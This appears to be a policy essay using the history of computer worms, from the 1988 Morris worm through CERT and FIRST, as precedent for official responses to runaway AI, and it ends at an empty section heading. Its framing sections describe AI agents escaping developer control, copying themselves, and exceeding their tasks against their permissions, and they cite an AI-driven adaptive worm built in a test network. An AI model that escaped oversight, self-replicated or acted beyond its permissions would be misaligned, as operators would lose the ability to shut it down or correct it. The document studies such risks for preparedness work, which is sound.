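# Computer worms as precedents for official responses to runaway AI

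## Computer worms, runaway AI and the kinds of official response

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without human action. The first one to make international news began spreading in November 1988, and large outbreaks have recurred since. Each time, governments, universities and companies had to stop a program that its author could no longer recall, on machines belonging to thousands of unrelated owners.

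Some writers on AI policy have recently turned to the history of computer worms for precedents, because officials have nearly four decades of experience with worms and little with runaway AI. Runaway AI is an AI system that acts, and may copy itself, outside the control of the people responsible for it. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* is about AI agents that escaped their developer's control in 2026. AI agents are AI models connected to tools so that they can carry out a task over many steps by themselves. The essay presents the institutions built after the 1988 worm as "the most relevant chapter for our agentic age".

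### What a worm is made of

*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) distinguishes worms from viruses, though people often use the words interchangeably. A worm runs independently and sends a full working copy of itself to other machines. A virus is code that adds itself to another program and does nothing until somebody runs that program. The word "worm" comes from the "tapeworm" programs in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Researchers at the Xerox PARC laboratory borrowed it for programs that travelled around a network doing useful work. Because those early worms were harmless, some people wanted another name for the destructive program of 1988. Spafford argued that the name should depend on how a program spreads, because its intent and effect are hard to judge.

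The line between worms and viruses is not sharp. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, widened their definition of a worm to include code that hides inside ordinary user activity, as long as the user's action is not central to setting it off. Peter Szor, an antivirus researcher, went further in the 2005 book chapter *Strategies of Computer Worms* and counted all worms as a subclass of viruses. In a guide for the US standards agency NIST, *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, Souppaya and Scarfone (2013) advised organisations not to spend much time on the old categories, since one set of procedures now served for all of them. The distinction still matters for the history of official responses because a program that does not have to wait for someone to open a file can spread faster than people can repair the damage.

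Most worms have the same few parts. The first is a way in, usually an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to take control of a machine. Worms can also get in by guessing passwords. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, identifies the development of top-grade exploits as the main technical bottleneck for worms that destroy data.

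A worm also needs a way to find targets. The crudest is scanning, which means trying network addresses in order or at random. Scanning works, but it produces a burst of strange traffic that defenders can detect. Another method is to read the addresses of other machines, or of email contacts, from files on the infected machine. This produces less strange traffic because the infected machine contacts only a few others that it already deals with.

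A copying routine moves the worm to the new machine. Some worms send all their code with the exploit, while others send a small starter program that connects back and fetches the rest. The payload is the code that does whatever the author wanted beyond spreading, such as sending spam or flooding a website with traffic. Weaver and colleagues found that having no payload, or one that did not work, was by far the most common case. Such worms still did harm, because the copying alone overloaded machines and networks.

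Some worms also have a remote control channel, through which the author can send orders or new exploits to the copies. Without one, the author has no more control over the worm than anyone else. A few authors built in an end date. Szor describes one such worm, Welchia, which shut itself down on schedule in early 2004. Many others tried to do this but made coding errors, and their worms never stopped.

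### Three ways to stop one

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), borrowed a standard equation from epidemiology to describe an outbreak. If *i* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, then

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

where β is the contact rate, the average rate at which one infected machine reaches vulnerable ones. For a worm that guesses addresses at random, β = rN/2³². Here *r* is the number of guesses each infected machine makes per unit of time, *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² is the number of possible addresses under the internet's older addressing system. While *i* is small, growth is exponential, which is why an hour's delay at the start costs far more than an hour's delay later.

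One defence is a patch, which is a software change that removes the flaw. Each machine that receives it drops out of *N*. Patching is the most lasting defence, but programmers need days to write and test a patch, and then every owner has to install it. Moore and colleagues report that in one outbreak in 2001, it took sixteen days to remove the flaw from most of the affected machines, and thousands still had it after six weeks.

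Filtering or disconnecting the network is quicker. Operators can block the type of traffic the worm uses, refuse everything from machines they know to be infected, or unplug entirely. This lowers β by stopping probes before they arrive, and operators can do it without understanding the flaw. But in simulations by Moore and colleagues, filtering held back a realistic worm only when the filtering started automatically within minutes and covered nearly all the paths across the internet. Blocking a service also cuts off its legitimate users, and in 1988 some sites that unplugged themselves to keep the worm out missed the messages explaining how to remove it.

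The remaining method is to cut the control channel. If a worm has to contact a particular server or web address for orders or its own files, that address is a choke point, a resource the worm depends on and defenders can block. Seizing it can affect every copy at once. The infected machines stay infected, though, and the worm keeps spreading if its copying routine does not need the channel. Some worms have no such choke point. Weaver and colleagues point out that when the copies pass files directly among themselves, defenders have no single source to remove.

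These methods depend on different people. Software makers write patches and computer owners install them, network operators filter traffic, and a control address may belong to a company in another country that has never heard of the outbreak. A response team (also called a CERT or CSIRT) receives reports of computer attacks and coordinates the repair among these groups.

### What counts as runaway AI

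Most researchers use the phrase "loss of control" but have not agreed on what it covers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the existing definitions and found no consensus that a decision-maker could act on. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". Taken literally, it covers both a chatbot that gets round one of its own restrictions and a system that nobody can ever switch off.

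The strictest of the prominent definitions of loss of control is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare. It reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists self-replication among the possible causes. Runaway AI, as defined above, is closer to the European version and includes episodes that end within a day. That suits a comparison with worms, which people eventually brought under control or outlasted. Worms offer little guidance on an AI system from which control could never be recovered. They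 also have no bearing on what researchers call passive loss of control, in which there is no outbreak to contain because people gradually hand important decisions to AI systems until oversight stops being practical.

Even within this narrower field, three situations get confused.

In malicious use, a person directs an AI system to do harm, such as breaking into a bank, and the system complies. Police can look for the user, and a company that hosts the model can close the account. Closing the account is not an option with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, because the developer cannot recall it.

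A different problem arises when an agent exceeds its task, taking a harmful step that nobody asked for and that its permissions don't allow in order to do its assigned work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) addresses this sort of case, defining loss of control as models "diverging from authorized constraints" so far that an operator can no longer prevent or limit the result. Usually, however, the agent still runs on computers that its operator owns, so the operator can turn it off after noticing the problem, and there is a company to hold responsible.

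Shutting down one machine does not stop an AI system that has copied itself, because the other copies keep running, perhaps on computers whose owners do not know they are there. This is the case most like a worm, and the evidence on it is changing quickly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. But it covered only systems available up to mid-2025. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) has since described a working worm, built inside a sealed test network, that uses an AI model to find a way into each machine.

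One incident can pass from one of these situations to another, and the right response changes with it. A criminal could release a self-copying system on purpose and then lose control of it, which is roughly what happened to several worm authors. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that a system working against its operators calls for a planned series of escalating measures, while automatic circuit breakers suit failures that stop once people break the connections between systems. Containing a system that works against its operators is not enough, since dormant copies could start again when the restrictions lift. Worm responders face a similar problem, because an unpatched machine that goes back online can catch the same worm again.

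### Four levels of response

Official responses to worms fall into four levels, according to who acts and how far anyone has to comply.

| Level | Who acts | What they do | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical coordination | Response teams, software makers, network operators | Share warnings, distribute patches, block traffic | Nobody; cooperation rests on trust |
| 2. National law and agencies | One government | Pass criminal laws, fund agencies, require reports | People and organisations under that government |
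| 3. Voluntary norms between states | Governments together | Endorse standards of conduct politically | Nobody legally, though other states can complain |
| 4. Binding rules between states | Governments by treaty | Accept obligations that other parties can legally hold them to | The states that join |

A government can work at several levels at once, and a higher one does not replace those below it. The first level looks the easiest, but in practice it took years. In a study of incident response between 1989 and 2005, cited by the Foundation for American Innovation, Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke concluded that the central difficulty was trust, because the informal circle of acquaintances that had dealt with the 1988 worm did not scale to a commercial internet full of strangers. Trust is still a problem. *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), a retrospective from CERIAS, Purdue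 University's security research centre, includes the complaint that organisations still refuse to disclose break-ins, which slows everyone else's response.

Two kinds of action do not fit neatly into the table. The first is attribution, which means establishing and sometimes publicly stating who was behind an attack. A state can do this alone or with allies, and it can support a criminal charge at the second level or a complaint at the third. The second is treaties against computer crime, which in form belong at the fourth level because they are binding, but they require states to pursue criminals. They do not restrict what states themselves may build and release, which is the part of the fourth level that matters most when a government's own program escapes.

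Even the lower levels of official response to runaway AI were little developed when Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) surveyed them for the research organisation RAND in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found no common framework among governments for analysing such an incident, and no clear threshold at which one should set off an emergency response.

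### Which worms make useful precedents

A past outbreak is most informative about runaway AI when it has three features. First, the program copied itself, so stopping its author did not stop the harm. Second, it crossed borders, so no single authority could order the repair. Third, its origin was accidental or unknown, so people had to respond before they knew whom to blame, and threats of punishment could do little to prevent the outbreak. An ordinary data theft, however large, lacks the first feature. Worms built by governments are harder to classify because they were created deliberately but some of their spread was unintended.

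The comparison is weakest on how attacks are developed. The author of an ordinary worm decides its behaviour before release, including which exploits it carries. A control channel can deliver new exploits later, but a person has to write them first. A worm that runs on an AI model can instead work out an attack for each machine from what it finds there.

A response team's efficiency depends largely on that fixed behaviour. A few specialists could analyse one captured copy and apply what they learned to all the others. One patch closed the same hole everywhere. Moore and colleagues note that one description of the worm's traffic was enough to filter any number of copies, provided the worm did not rewrite its own code. These methods are less effective against an adaptive attacker, which can look for another hole after one is closed. The 2026 test worm also ran on an open-weight model on a single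 local graphics chip, so no outside company could have cut it off.

This difference probably matters more for the technical lessons than for the political ones. Whether governments will accept limits on what they release depends on what they hope to gain from such programs and whether anyone can catch them breaking the rules, and neither changes much with how a program chooses its next target. Worm outbreaks led governments to fund response teams, write laws and set up agencies, and states later endorsed voluntary norms for conduct in cyberspace. Yet no treaty specifically limits the self-spreading code that a government may write or release, even though some of the costliest worms drew on governments' own work. Why did worms lead states to adopt the first levels of response but not the last?

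## The first central response team: the Morris worm of 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a computer science graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. The internet was then a research network of about 60,000 computers, and nobody ran it as a whole. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, describes it as more than 500 separate networks, with each site responsible for the security of its own machines. By morning the worm had reached most of the major research centres in the United States, and they had no central office to call.

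### How the worm got in and why it overloaded machines

The worm ran only on Sun-3 and VAX computers that used a version of the Berkeley UNIX operating system. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) describes how it broke in. One way was through sendmail, the program that delivered email. Sendmail had a debugging option that let testers send commands in place of an address, and many sites had left it on. Another was through fingerd, a small program that provided information about a machine's users. Fingerd didn't check the length of its input, so the worm sent it 536 bytes, more than it had room for, and the excess overwrote memory so that the machine ran the worm's own instructions.

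The worm also guessed passwords. It tried the account name, the owner's names, a built-in list of 432 words and finally the machine's spelling dictionary. Some sites reported that it quickly found more than half of their passwords. Some users had listed other machines as trusted so that they could log in without a password, and the worm read these lists and logged in the same way.

The worm overloaded machines with copies of itself, but it did not delete or alter files. Morris wrote each copy to look for another on the same machine. If it found one, a random choice decided which of the two was supposed to quit. But one copy in seven skipped the check and never quit. Spafford suspected that this was a precaution against administrators who might run a fake copy to make the real ones quit, and he thought it was probably the main cause of the overload. A machine that the worm entered seventy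 times would collect about ten permanent copies, even if the check worked perfectly for all the others.

The worm's check for other copies on the same machine did not work perfectly. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis by members of the MIT team that studied the worm, found that copies arriving within a few seconds of each other could miss one another and then ignore all later checks. On a slow machine the check timed out, so the machines with the most copies were the worst at removing them. Even a copy that lost the coin toss to decide which one would quit kept guessing passwords for a while first. The extra copies also made extra attacks on other machines. The MIT team believed that the worm therefore spread much faster than its author expected, and that people noticed it for that reason.

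Spafford, writing before any trial, declined to guess whether Morris meant to do harm. He noted that the code contained nothing destructive and no means of halting it. The historians Slayton and Clarke, in *Trusting Infrastructure* (2020), describe the worm as an experiment that Morris intended to be innocuous.

### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

Most accounts, including the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018), say that the worm infected 6,000 of the internet's 60,000 machines. The figure comes from a television interview on the Thursday night, when two computing managers at MIT told a Boston crew that the internet had 60,000 host computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. The chronology in *With Microscope and Tweezers* calls the 10% rate "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole internet, and many left out how it had been estimated.

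GAO objected that other sites did not have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. It cited a Harvard researcher who had asked users around the internet and estimated that between 1,000 and 3,000 machines were infected. That range is also uncertain. A message from Stanford reported that the worm had reached most of the UNIX machines on campus, about 2,500 of them, which would leave few infections for all other sites even if the total was 3,000.

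The cost is no better established. The same Harvard researcher estimated between $100,000 and $10 million, while a trade magazine article, Zalud (1989), in *Viruses*, gave $96 million. Two government sites calculated their own losses, mostly in staff time, at $72,500 for NASA's Ames Research Center and $100,000 for the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore laboratory. Together, those losses exceed the low end of the Harvard researcher's range. GAO said there was no official count partly because no organisation was responsible for making one.

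### Two days of improvisation

Staff at MIT's Media Lab noticed strange processes on their machines after 10 p.m. on Wednesday, assumed the cause was a local fault, killed the processes and went out to dinner. Around midnight, security staff at Livermore called in officials, who put together a six-person team and kept in touch with Berkeley by phone. At 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, Andy Sudduth of Harvard sent an anonymous warning to a technical mailing list. It gave three steps for stopping the worm, including one for the hole in fingerd, which apparently nobody fighting the worm had yet found. The message took 26 hours to reach MIT because it was stuck for 20 of them at a mail relay that was offline for most of the crisis.

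Programmers at Berkeley posted the first fix, for sendmail, just before 6 a.m. Livermore installed it on one machine and reconnected the machine as a test, but the worm got back in. Around 8 a.m. a Berkeley programmer worked out that the worm also spread through fingerd and emailed a colleague, who did not read the message until the crisis was over. MIT staff made the same discovery that evening. Berkeley posted a fix for fingerd at 10:18 p.m., about fourteen hours after its programmer had identified the problem.

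An hour earlier Spafford, at Purdue University, had made a mailing list from the addresses he had been writing to all day. Eichin and Rochlis called it invaluable, because it seemed to have the right people on it and worked almost in real time despite the outages. Through Thursday night, groups at MIT and Berkeley separately translated the worm's machine code into code people could read. Exchanging the results was awkward. When the MIT group rang Berkeley at 5:45 a.m. on Friday, they had trouble persuading the man who answered that they were not the attacker. They gave him a number he could check in a public directory, but he never called back.

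Administrators had the same doubt about the fixes. Few could tell whether a patch that arrived in the middle of the night under a Berkeley programmer's name would close a hole or open a new one. The Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory had no UNIX expert on site. According to its account in the papers attached to the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), staff received conflicting advice and could not establish who had written a patch or whether it was reliable. They got their first patch on Thursday evening.

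Many sites disconnected from the network, which was crude but very effective for a single site. Turning off only the mail was much worse, because the worm had other ways in and the warnings and fixes travelled mainly by mail. It also cut off warnings to sites further along that relied on the same mail machines. Eichin and Rochlis called shutting off mail a serious mistake. The Defense Communications Agency closed the links between Milnet, the military's unclassified network, and the research network Arpanet at 11:30 a.m. on Thursday, after the worm had already crossed, and kept them closed for almost a day. MIT and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, which let them work together.

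Most sites were clean by Friday evening. Almost a month later, though, some had reportedly still not reconnected their computers.

### From the post-mortem to CERT

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, a branch of the National Security Agency, brought together more than 75 researchers and administrators to review the attack. They agreed that university specialists who already knew one another had stopped the worm and that government staff had played a small part. They unanimously backed eleven recommendations, including a centre where site managers could report problems and get solutions, a bank of telephone lines to broadcast recorded instructions if the network failed, and continued good relations with what the participants called the "old boy network". Eichin and Rochlis, who attended, doubted that suggestions so easy to agree with would be effective. They also noted that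 no software or computer maker had taken part.

A memo of the same date from DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had sponsored the internet's development, proposed a more ambitious body, a National Computer Infection Action Team with three tiers. Generals and admirals at the top would have enough authority to permit a fast response. Government staff would support them, and elite programmers from industry, universities and government would do the real work, serving fixed terms as a mark of distinction. The memo also warned that a formal mechanism had to be at least as efficient as the informal one that had just worked.

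DARPA instead founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which could call on outside experts but had no comparable authority. A memo to the Secretary of Defense, which officials cleared by phone on 18 November, mentions a prototype centre that the Software Engineering Institute was setting up for DARPA, and GAO also dates CERT to mid-November. Spafford attributed the decision to found CERT to a separate break-in on Milnet on 29 November, when officials cut the links to Arpanet again and caused two days of rumours by describing this as a test. The break-in may have hurried the announcement, but it can hardly have prompted the plan.

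The Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Slayton and Clarke report that the institute and DARPA created CERT's charter with only "a handshake agreement" and put Richard Pethia, a programme manager at the institute, in charge. The Defense Department announced the team on 6 December 1988, and the first call came that night. By the end of the week, Pethia had found four people to work on it part-time.

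Few members of Pethia's team had been in the group that defeated the worm, and some had no experience of computer security. Mark Zajicek, an engineer who already worked for Pethia, answered phones and passed problems to colleagues who understood them. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, joined in because the team was short of people, and later became a leader in helping other teams get started. DARPA's announcement (1988) argued that the centre's role was to coordinate experts elsewhere, because no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house for so many kinds of machine. By the time of GAO's report, CERT had a five-person centre and more than 100 specialists on call.

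### What CERT could and could not do

CERT received reports at any hour, got someone competent to check them, and passed on warnings and fixes. Each task addressed a problem from November. Someone who found a new hole could now report it to CERT instead of emailing a colleague who might not read the message. An administrator who was suspicious of a patch could ring a known number to check it. The Pentagon's assessment team had specifically asked for a centre that could authenticate the source of corrections.

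GAO wrote that "CERT has no authority". The team could recommend that a site install a patch or that a company write one, but it could not order them to do so, inspect a network, or punish anyone. CERT's staff knew that people would follow their advice only if they found it credible.

Break-ins at several sites in November and December 1988 made the limits clear. The intruders used a flaw in a file-transfer program for which Berkeley had sent out a patch in October. Mitre, a research corporation, had patched many of its computers but not the one that the intruders entered. Livermore had patched its Berkeley UNIX machines, but the maker of its other computers had not yet supplied a fix, so a faster warning would not have helped. Officials at one large vendor told GAO that a single flaw could require about twelve different patches, and that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions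 of dollars.

There was also disagreement about how much of the internet CERT covered. Spafford understood that it served only Arpanet and Milnet, but DARPA's announcement offered the service to research users of the whole internet. Spafford also complained that CERT had sought little help from the universities and companies that had produced the solution to the worm. Both DARPA and CERT expected other networks to form their own teams, which Spafford feared could produce rivalry. In February 1989, the Energy Department began setting up a team at Livermore, the Computer Incident Advisory Capability (CIAC), to handle emergencies within the department, keep a database of flaws and fixes, and train staff.

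GAO supported the new teams but did not think they were enough, because nobody yet set security policy for the internet as a whole. It recommended that the president's science adviser coordinate a group of agencies that funded research networks, and that this group provide policy and direction. This would have gone beyond CERT's role as a switchboard, though the proposal was still for American agencies to manage networks they funded.

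### The prosecution of Morris

Punishing Morris was up to the courts, and in the spring of 1989 it was not clear that the law covered what he had done. No federal statute mentioned worms or viruses. The closest was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which made it a crime to access certain computers intentionally and without authorisation if this damaged information or prevented authorised use, and caused others a loss of $1,000 or more. The act did not define "access". GAO asked whether a program that arrived by email, which anyone was allowed to send, had entered without authorisation, and whether slowing a machine down counted as preventing its use. Nobody had yet tried such a case in a federal court.

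In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the act. According to eWeek's *Outliving the Worm*, his sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,000 fine. The case established that the government could punish a worm's author under existing law, which removed one reason for Congress to pass a law specifically against worms.

### Why the matter stayed domestic

GAO recorded Morris worm infections at several sites overseas, but stopping the worm did not require any foreign government's help. American agencies ran the main networks, and American programmers wrote the fixes.

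The nationality of the worm's author probably mattered more. In the first days officials did not know who was responsible. CERIAS recalls that a recent computer espionage case, which the astronomer Cliff Stoll later described in *The Cuckoo's Egg*, had heightened their concern about the worm's origin and purpose. Then the *New York Times* named Morris, and the case went to a grand jury in Syracuse, New York. Because Morris was American, officials did not have to seek extradition or accuse a foreign government.

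One agency's control of the money explains the speed of the response better than the fact that the response was domestic. DARPA already sponsored Arpanet and the Software Engineering Institute, so it could start CERT without a new law or anyone else's consent. But four other federal agencies also ran research networks, and the sites managed their own computers, so an informal agreement between DARPA and one of its contractors could not give CERT power over any of them.

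There was little pressure for new rules because the worm did no lasting damage. It took up people's time, but it destroyed no data and did not touch classified systems. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files, or stayed hidden for weeks while it changed them. That might well have led Congress to impose security requirements on the sites. It seems less likely to have led to rules between governments, since the culprit would still have been a student in upstate New York. After another worm infected machines around the world in 1989, the response teams themselves called for cooperation across borders, which led to FIRST, an international forum for such teams.

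## An international forum for response teams: the WANK worm and FIRST

On 16 October 1989, less than a year after CERT opened, the managers of NASA's Space Physics Analysis Network (SPAN) reported a new worm to it. SPAN ran on DECnet, a networking system that the Digital Equipment Corporation made for its own computers and that was separate from the internet. CERT/CC, as the American team is known (CC stands for Coordination Center), warned that the worm was "NOT A PRANK" and that it attacked only machines running Digital's VMS operating system. The worm got in through weak passwords, altered command files, created a new account and left serious security holes open.

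Three days before Christmas 1988, someone released a worm onto the international DECnet network from a computer at a Swiss university. It became known as the Father Christmas worm. Sisson (1989), SPAN's security manager, estimated that 6,000 machines around the world received it, though only a small share of them ran it. CERT/CC found the WANK worm very similar to it.

The new worm also looked like a joke. It changed the announcement on each infected machine to "Worms Against Nuclear Killers", or WANK, a vulgar word in British and Australian slang. Cybereason's *The WANK Worm Part 2*, an episode of the podcast Malicious Life, quotes the line below it: "You talk of times of peace for all and then prepare for war". NASA was about to launch Galileo, a spacecraft bound for Jupiter with plutonium on board. According to the podcast, NASA put the chance of a radiation leak from a launch disaster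 at 1 in 2,700, and protesters gathered near the launch site.

People first thought the worm came from France, according to cyberTAP, a cybersecurity programme at Purdue University. They later suspected Australia, partly because the line about peace and war comes from a song by the Australian rock band Midnight Oil, who opposed nuclear power. Nobody has established who wrote the worm.

### Several teams, one worm

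The outbreak was small. *Tools available to check the spread of the "WANK" Worm* (1989), a bulletin from CIAC, the Energy Department's response team, counted about 60 to 70 infected systems by 20 October and noted that the spread seemed to be slowing. The worm matters mainly for what went wrong when people tried to analyse it.

Computer scientists at different sites each took apart a copy of the worm independently. They made small errors in working out what it did, so their descriptions did not match. Slayton and Clarke explain that these errors hid the fact that everyone was studying the same worm. A group that does not know this cannot tell that its fix would also work elsewhere, or that another group has already done the same work.

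The worm's author may have added to the confusion by releasing a second version. NASA slides published by MuckRock, a site that obtains government records, describe an attack in two phases, in which an "improved version" followed the original. According to Cybereason, two system managers wrote a program that beat the first version, the attacker returned with a stronger one, and a French programmer wrote the program that finally defeated it. Two descriptions of the worm could therefore differ because an analyst had made a mistake or because the code was different, and analysts working separately had no easy way to tell which.

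By the autumn of 1989 several response teams existed, but they had no reliable way to exchange information. Responders later concluded that they could have acted faster if they had been able to share information "among trusted individuals".

### From the CERT System to FIRST

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) traces its founding to this failure. According to its own history, early teams had different purposes, funders and reporting rules, and struggled to work together across languages, time zones and technical conventions.

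The worm probably hastened a plan that already existed. In July and August 1989, before the worm appeared, CERT/CC and the standards agency NIST held the first of a series of workshops on incident response. Seventy-nine people registered, from companies such as IBM and AT&T as well as military, intelligence and police agencies. Few came from abroad. Some Canadian officials attended from the beginning, but no one came from France until 1990 or from Britain until 1991.

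In 1990, CERT/CC and ten other teams set up the "CERT System". Nine of the eleven were American government agencies, and the only foreign member was the French part of SPAN. Many responders had imagined several such systems, one for each country or region, but the name suggested a single system run from Pittsburgh. In 1992 the members renamed it FIRST.

FIRST remained mostly American after it took its new name. According to Slayton and Clarke's figures, 16 of its 21 teams were from the United States in 1993 (76%), and 42 of 59 in 1996 (71%). Teams from Korea and Japan joined in 1998, the first South American teams in 2002 and the first African teams in 2010. Later totals come from *FIRST*, a 2007 presentation by Houle, a member of CERT/CC, from FIRST's 2017 slides and from its *Annual Report 2025*.

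| Date | Member teams | Where they were based |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 11 | United States 10, France 1 |
| March 1993 | 21 | United States 16; Britain, France, the Netherlands, Denmark and Germany 1 each |
| September 1996 | 59 | United States 42, Europe 13, Australia 2, Israel 1, Mexico 1 |
| June 2007 | 188 | 41 countries |
| 2017 | 387 | 83 countries |
| 2025 | over 834 | 113 countries |

More recently, on the website for its 2027 conference, FIRST has advertised more than 900 member teams.

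### Why teams formed in Denmark and Australia

CERT/CC had a practical reason to help other countries set up teams, because people there were attacking American networks. To stop the attacks, it needed someone local who would answer the phone and could find the machine they came from.

Two hackers in Denmark tried to get into NASA's computers. NASA contacted CERT/CC and the computing centre that ran the Danish research network. The centre identified and caught the hackers with help from CERT/CC and the Danish police. The network formed its own response team, NORDUnet CERT, in the summer of 1991, and the team was a member of FIRST by 1993.

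The FBI had contacted Australian police about hackers as early as 1988, and Australians later came under suspicion over the WANK worm. In 1992, attackers used computers at three Australian universities to target government sites in the United States and Europe. NASA subsidised Australia's connection to the network, so the universities risked losing significant research funding if they failed to stop the attacks. Their staff worked together to stop the hackers and decided that they needed a permanent team. The Australian government turned down their request for money in late 1992, but they went ahead on a very small budget. The team opened in March 1993 and became AusCERT, which served all of Australia. It still operates, and AUSCERT's *Year in Review 2025* (2026) lists incident support, vulnerability management and threat intelligence among its services.

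Universities and research networks created these teams because they wanted to stay connected, and a foreign agency's complaint influenced them more than any instruction from their own governments. In South Korea, by contrast, the government set up a national team in 1996 as part of a law meant to encourage economic growth through the internet.

### Turning trust into procedure

FIRST's founders could not expect to know every new member personally, so they required an existing member to nominate each applicant and at least two-thirds of the steering committee to approve it. The applicant also had to state whom it served, whom to contact, how it handled incidents and how it could communicate securely.

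This procedure still depended on personal acquaintance. In July 1993, the founders of the Dutch and German academic teams met Barbara Fraser of CERT/CC at an internet engineering meeting in Amsterdam. They met again a month later at FIRST's conference in St. Louis, and Fraser soon helped the German team join FIRST by vouching for it. By 2017, FIRST required two sponsors and a visit to the applicant's site.

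FIRST also encouraged encryption. At its 1996 conference, members confirmed one another's encryption keys in person so that they could later check who had sent a message. By 1998 every applicant had to supply a key. The keys solved a problem from 1988, when the MIT group phoned Berkeley and could not prove who they were. They did not show whether a sender was competent or would keep a secret.

Those questions became harder as FIRST grew. By September 1996, companies were the largest group in the forum, with 23 of its 59 members. A task force on the forum's future warned that commercial teams might struggle to cooperate because they competed with one another or had promised their customers confidentiality. In 1998 a group led partly by FIRST members published a standard for what a response team should tell the public about itself, including whom it served and which incidents it handled, but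 teams that agreed on the standard could still doubt that a team they didn't know would follow it.

The Melissa virus tested the arrangement in March 1999. CERT/CC took calls from countries including Singapore and Qatar, and many teams reposted its advisory, so one analysis now reached much of the world. But FIRST took almost four days to collect reports from its members and compile a global summary. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, a founder of the German team, recalled that most of the global map was blank.

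Kossakowski and Moira West-Brown of CERT/CC argued that year that no single organisation was likely to win the trust of every nation. Later efforts were largely regional. European teams had already tried a shared coordination centre, EuroCERT, but some found it too "top-down" and the teams could not agree on its job. It closed in September 1999. A year later they started Trusted Introducer, a paid service that checked whether a team followed good practice. By 2006 it listed 92 teams as legitimate and had fully accredited 48. Asian and Pacific teams founded their own body, APCERT, in 2003. It charged no fees, admitted new teams if nobody on its steering committee objected within seven days, and translated between members' languages during incidents.

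The teams also tried to fix the fault that the WANK worm had exposed. Two teams could still report the same problem without realizing it was the same, because they had no common format for describing incidents. European teams began designing one in 2000, and it became an internet standard in 2007. Don Stikvoort, a founder of the Dutch team, made fun of how much it could describe. By 2007 it had so many options that two teams had to agree on how to fill it in before they could use it.

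Andrew Cormack, who ran the British academic team, suggested in 2003 that so much of the system stayed regional because trust might not scale beyond regional groups. Slayton and Clarke disagree that repair work is local by nature, since warnings and patches spread worldwide. In their view, the rest stayed regional because of how people built it. Responders came to trust colleagues they met often, usually at closed meetings followed by dinner, and those colleagues tended to live nearby. Money also came from regional bodies such as the European Commission, which paid for European training. Slayton and Clarke's explanation fits the record better, since Japanese teams travelled to meetings on several continents and built ties there. But those contacts took years to build, which suggests that a global system would be hard to set up quickly.

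Some practitioners thought FIRST had not moved far enough from its origins. One, quoted in IT World Canada's *Finishing FIRST*, compared it to an old boys' club, and Peter Hillier, who had helped set up Canada's first response centre, wanted formal relationships between organisations instead of something like a mailing list.

### The suspensions of 2019 and 2022

FIRST's admission rule examined how a team worked. Its best-known suspensions had more to do with where the member was based.

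In September 2019, FIRST suspended the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. TechNode (2019) reported that it did so to comply with changing American export rules. FIRST has to obey these rules because it is incorporated in the United States. Its spokesperson, quoted by TechTheLead, said that "we regret ending up in a position where we had to suspend Huawei's membership". When the news broke, both outlets warned that Huawei might lose access to information about threats, which could slow its patches and put its customers at risk. Neither outlet reported any actual harm.

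The following June, the American government let companies release certain technology to Huawei without a licence for work on international standards, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020), an alert from the law firm Wiley. That removed one obstacle to technical cooperation, but setting standards is different from exchanging confidential reports of attacks.

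The next suspensions came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Russian security company Kaspersky had joined in November 2020 through its industrial response team, after what Kaspersky (2020) called a "rigorous assessment". Sixteen months later, FIRST sent it a letter temporarily suspending its membership. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) objected that the decision called into question "the fundamental principle of trust". CovertAction Magazine, a publication hostile to American foreign policy, lists other suspended Russian teams, including those of the central bank and a subsidiary of Sberbank, and reports that FIRST also excluded Belarusian teams. If the list is right, its breadth suggests that FIRST suspended teams because of their nationality rather than their conduct.

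FIRST does not seem to have announced that Huawei or the Russian teams have returned. In August 2026 the directory of TF-CSIRT, the European teams' organisation, still listed the accreditation of Russia's RU-CERT as suspended. Meanwhile, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *The Ministry of Defence's Cyber Incident Response Center is now a member* that its team had joined FIRST, which by then had more than 700 teams.

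### A forum without governments as parties

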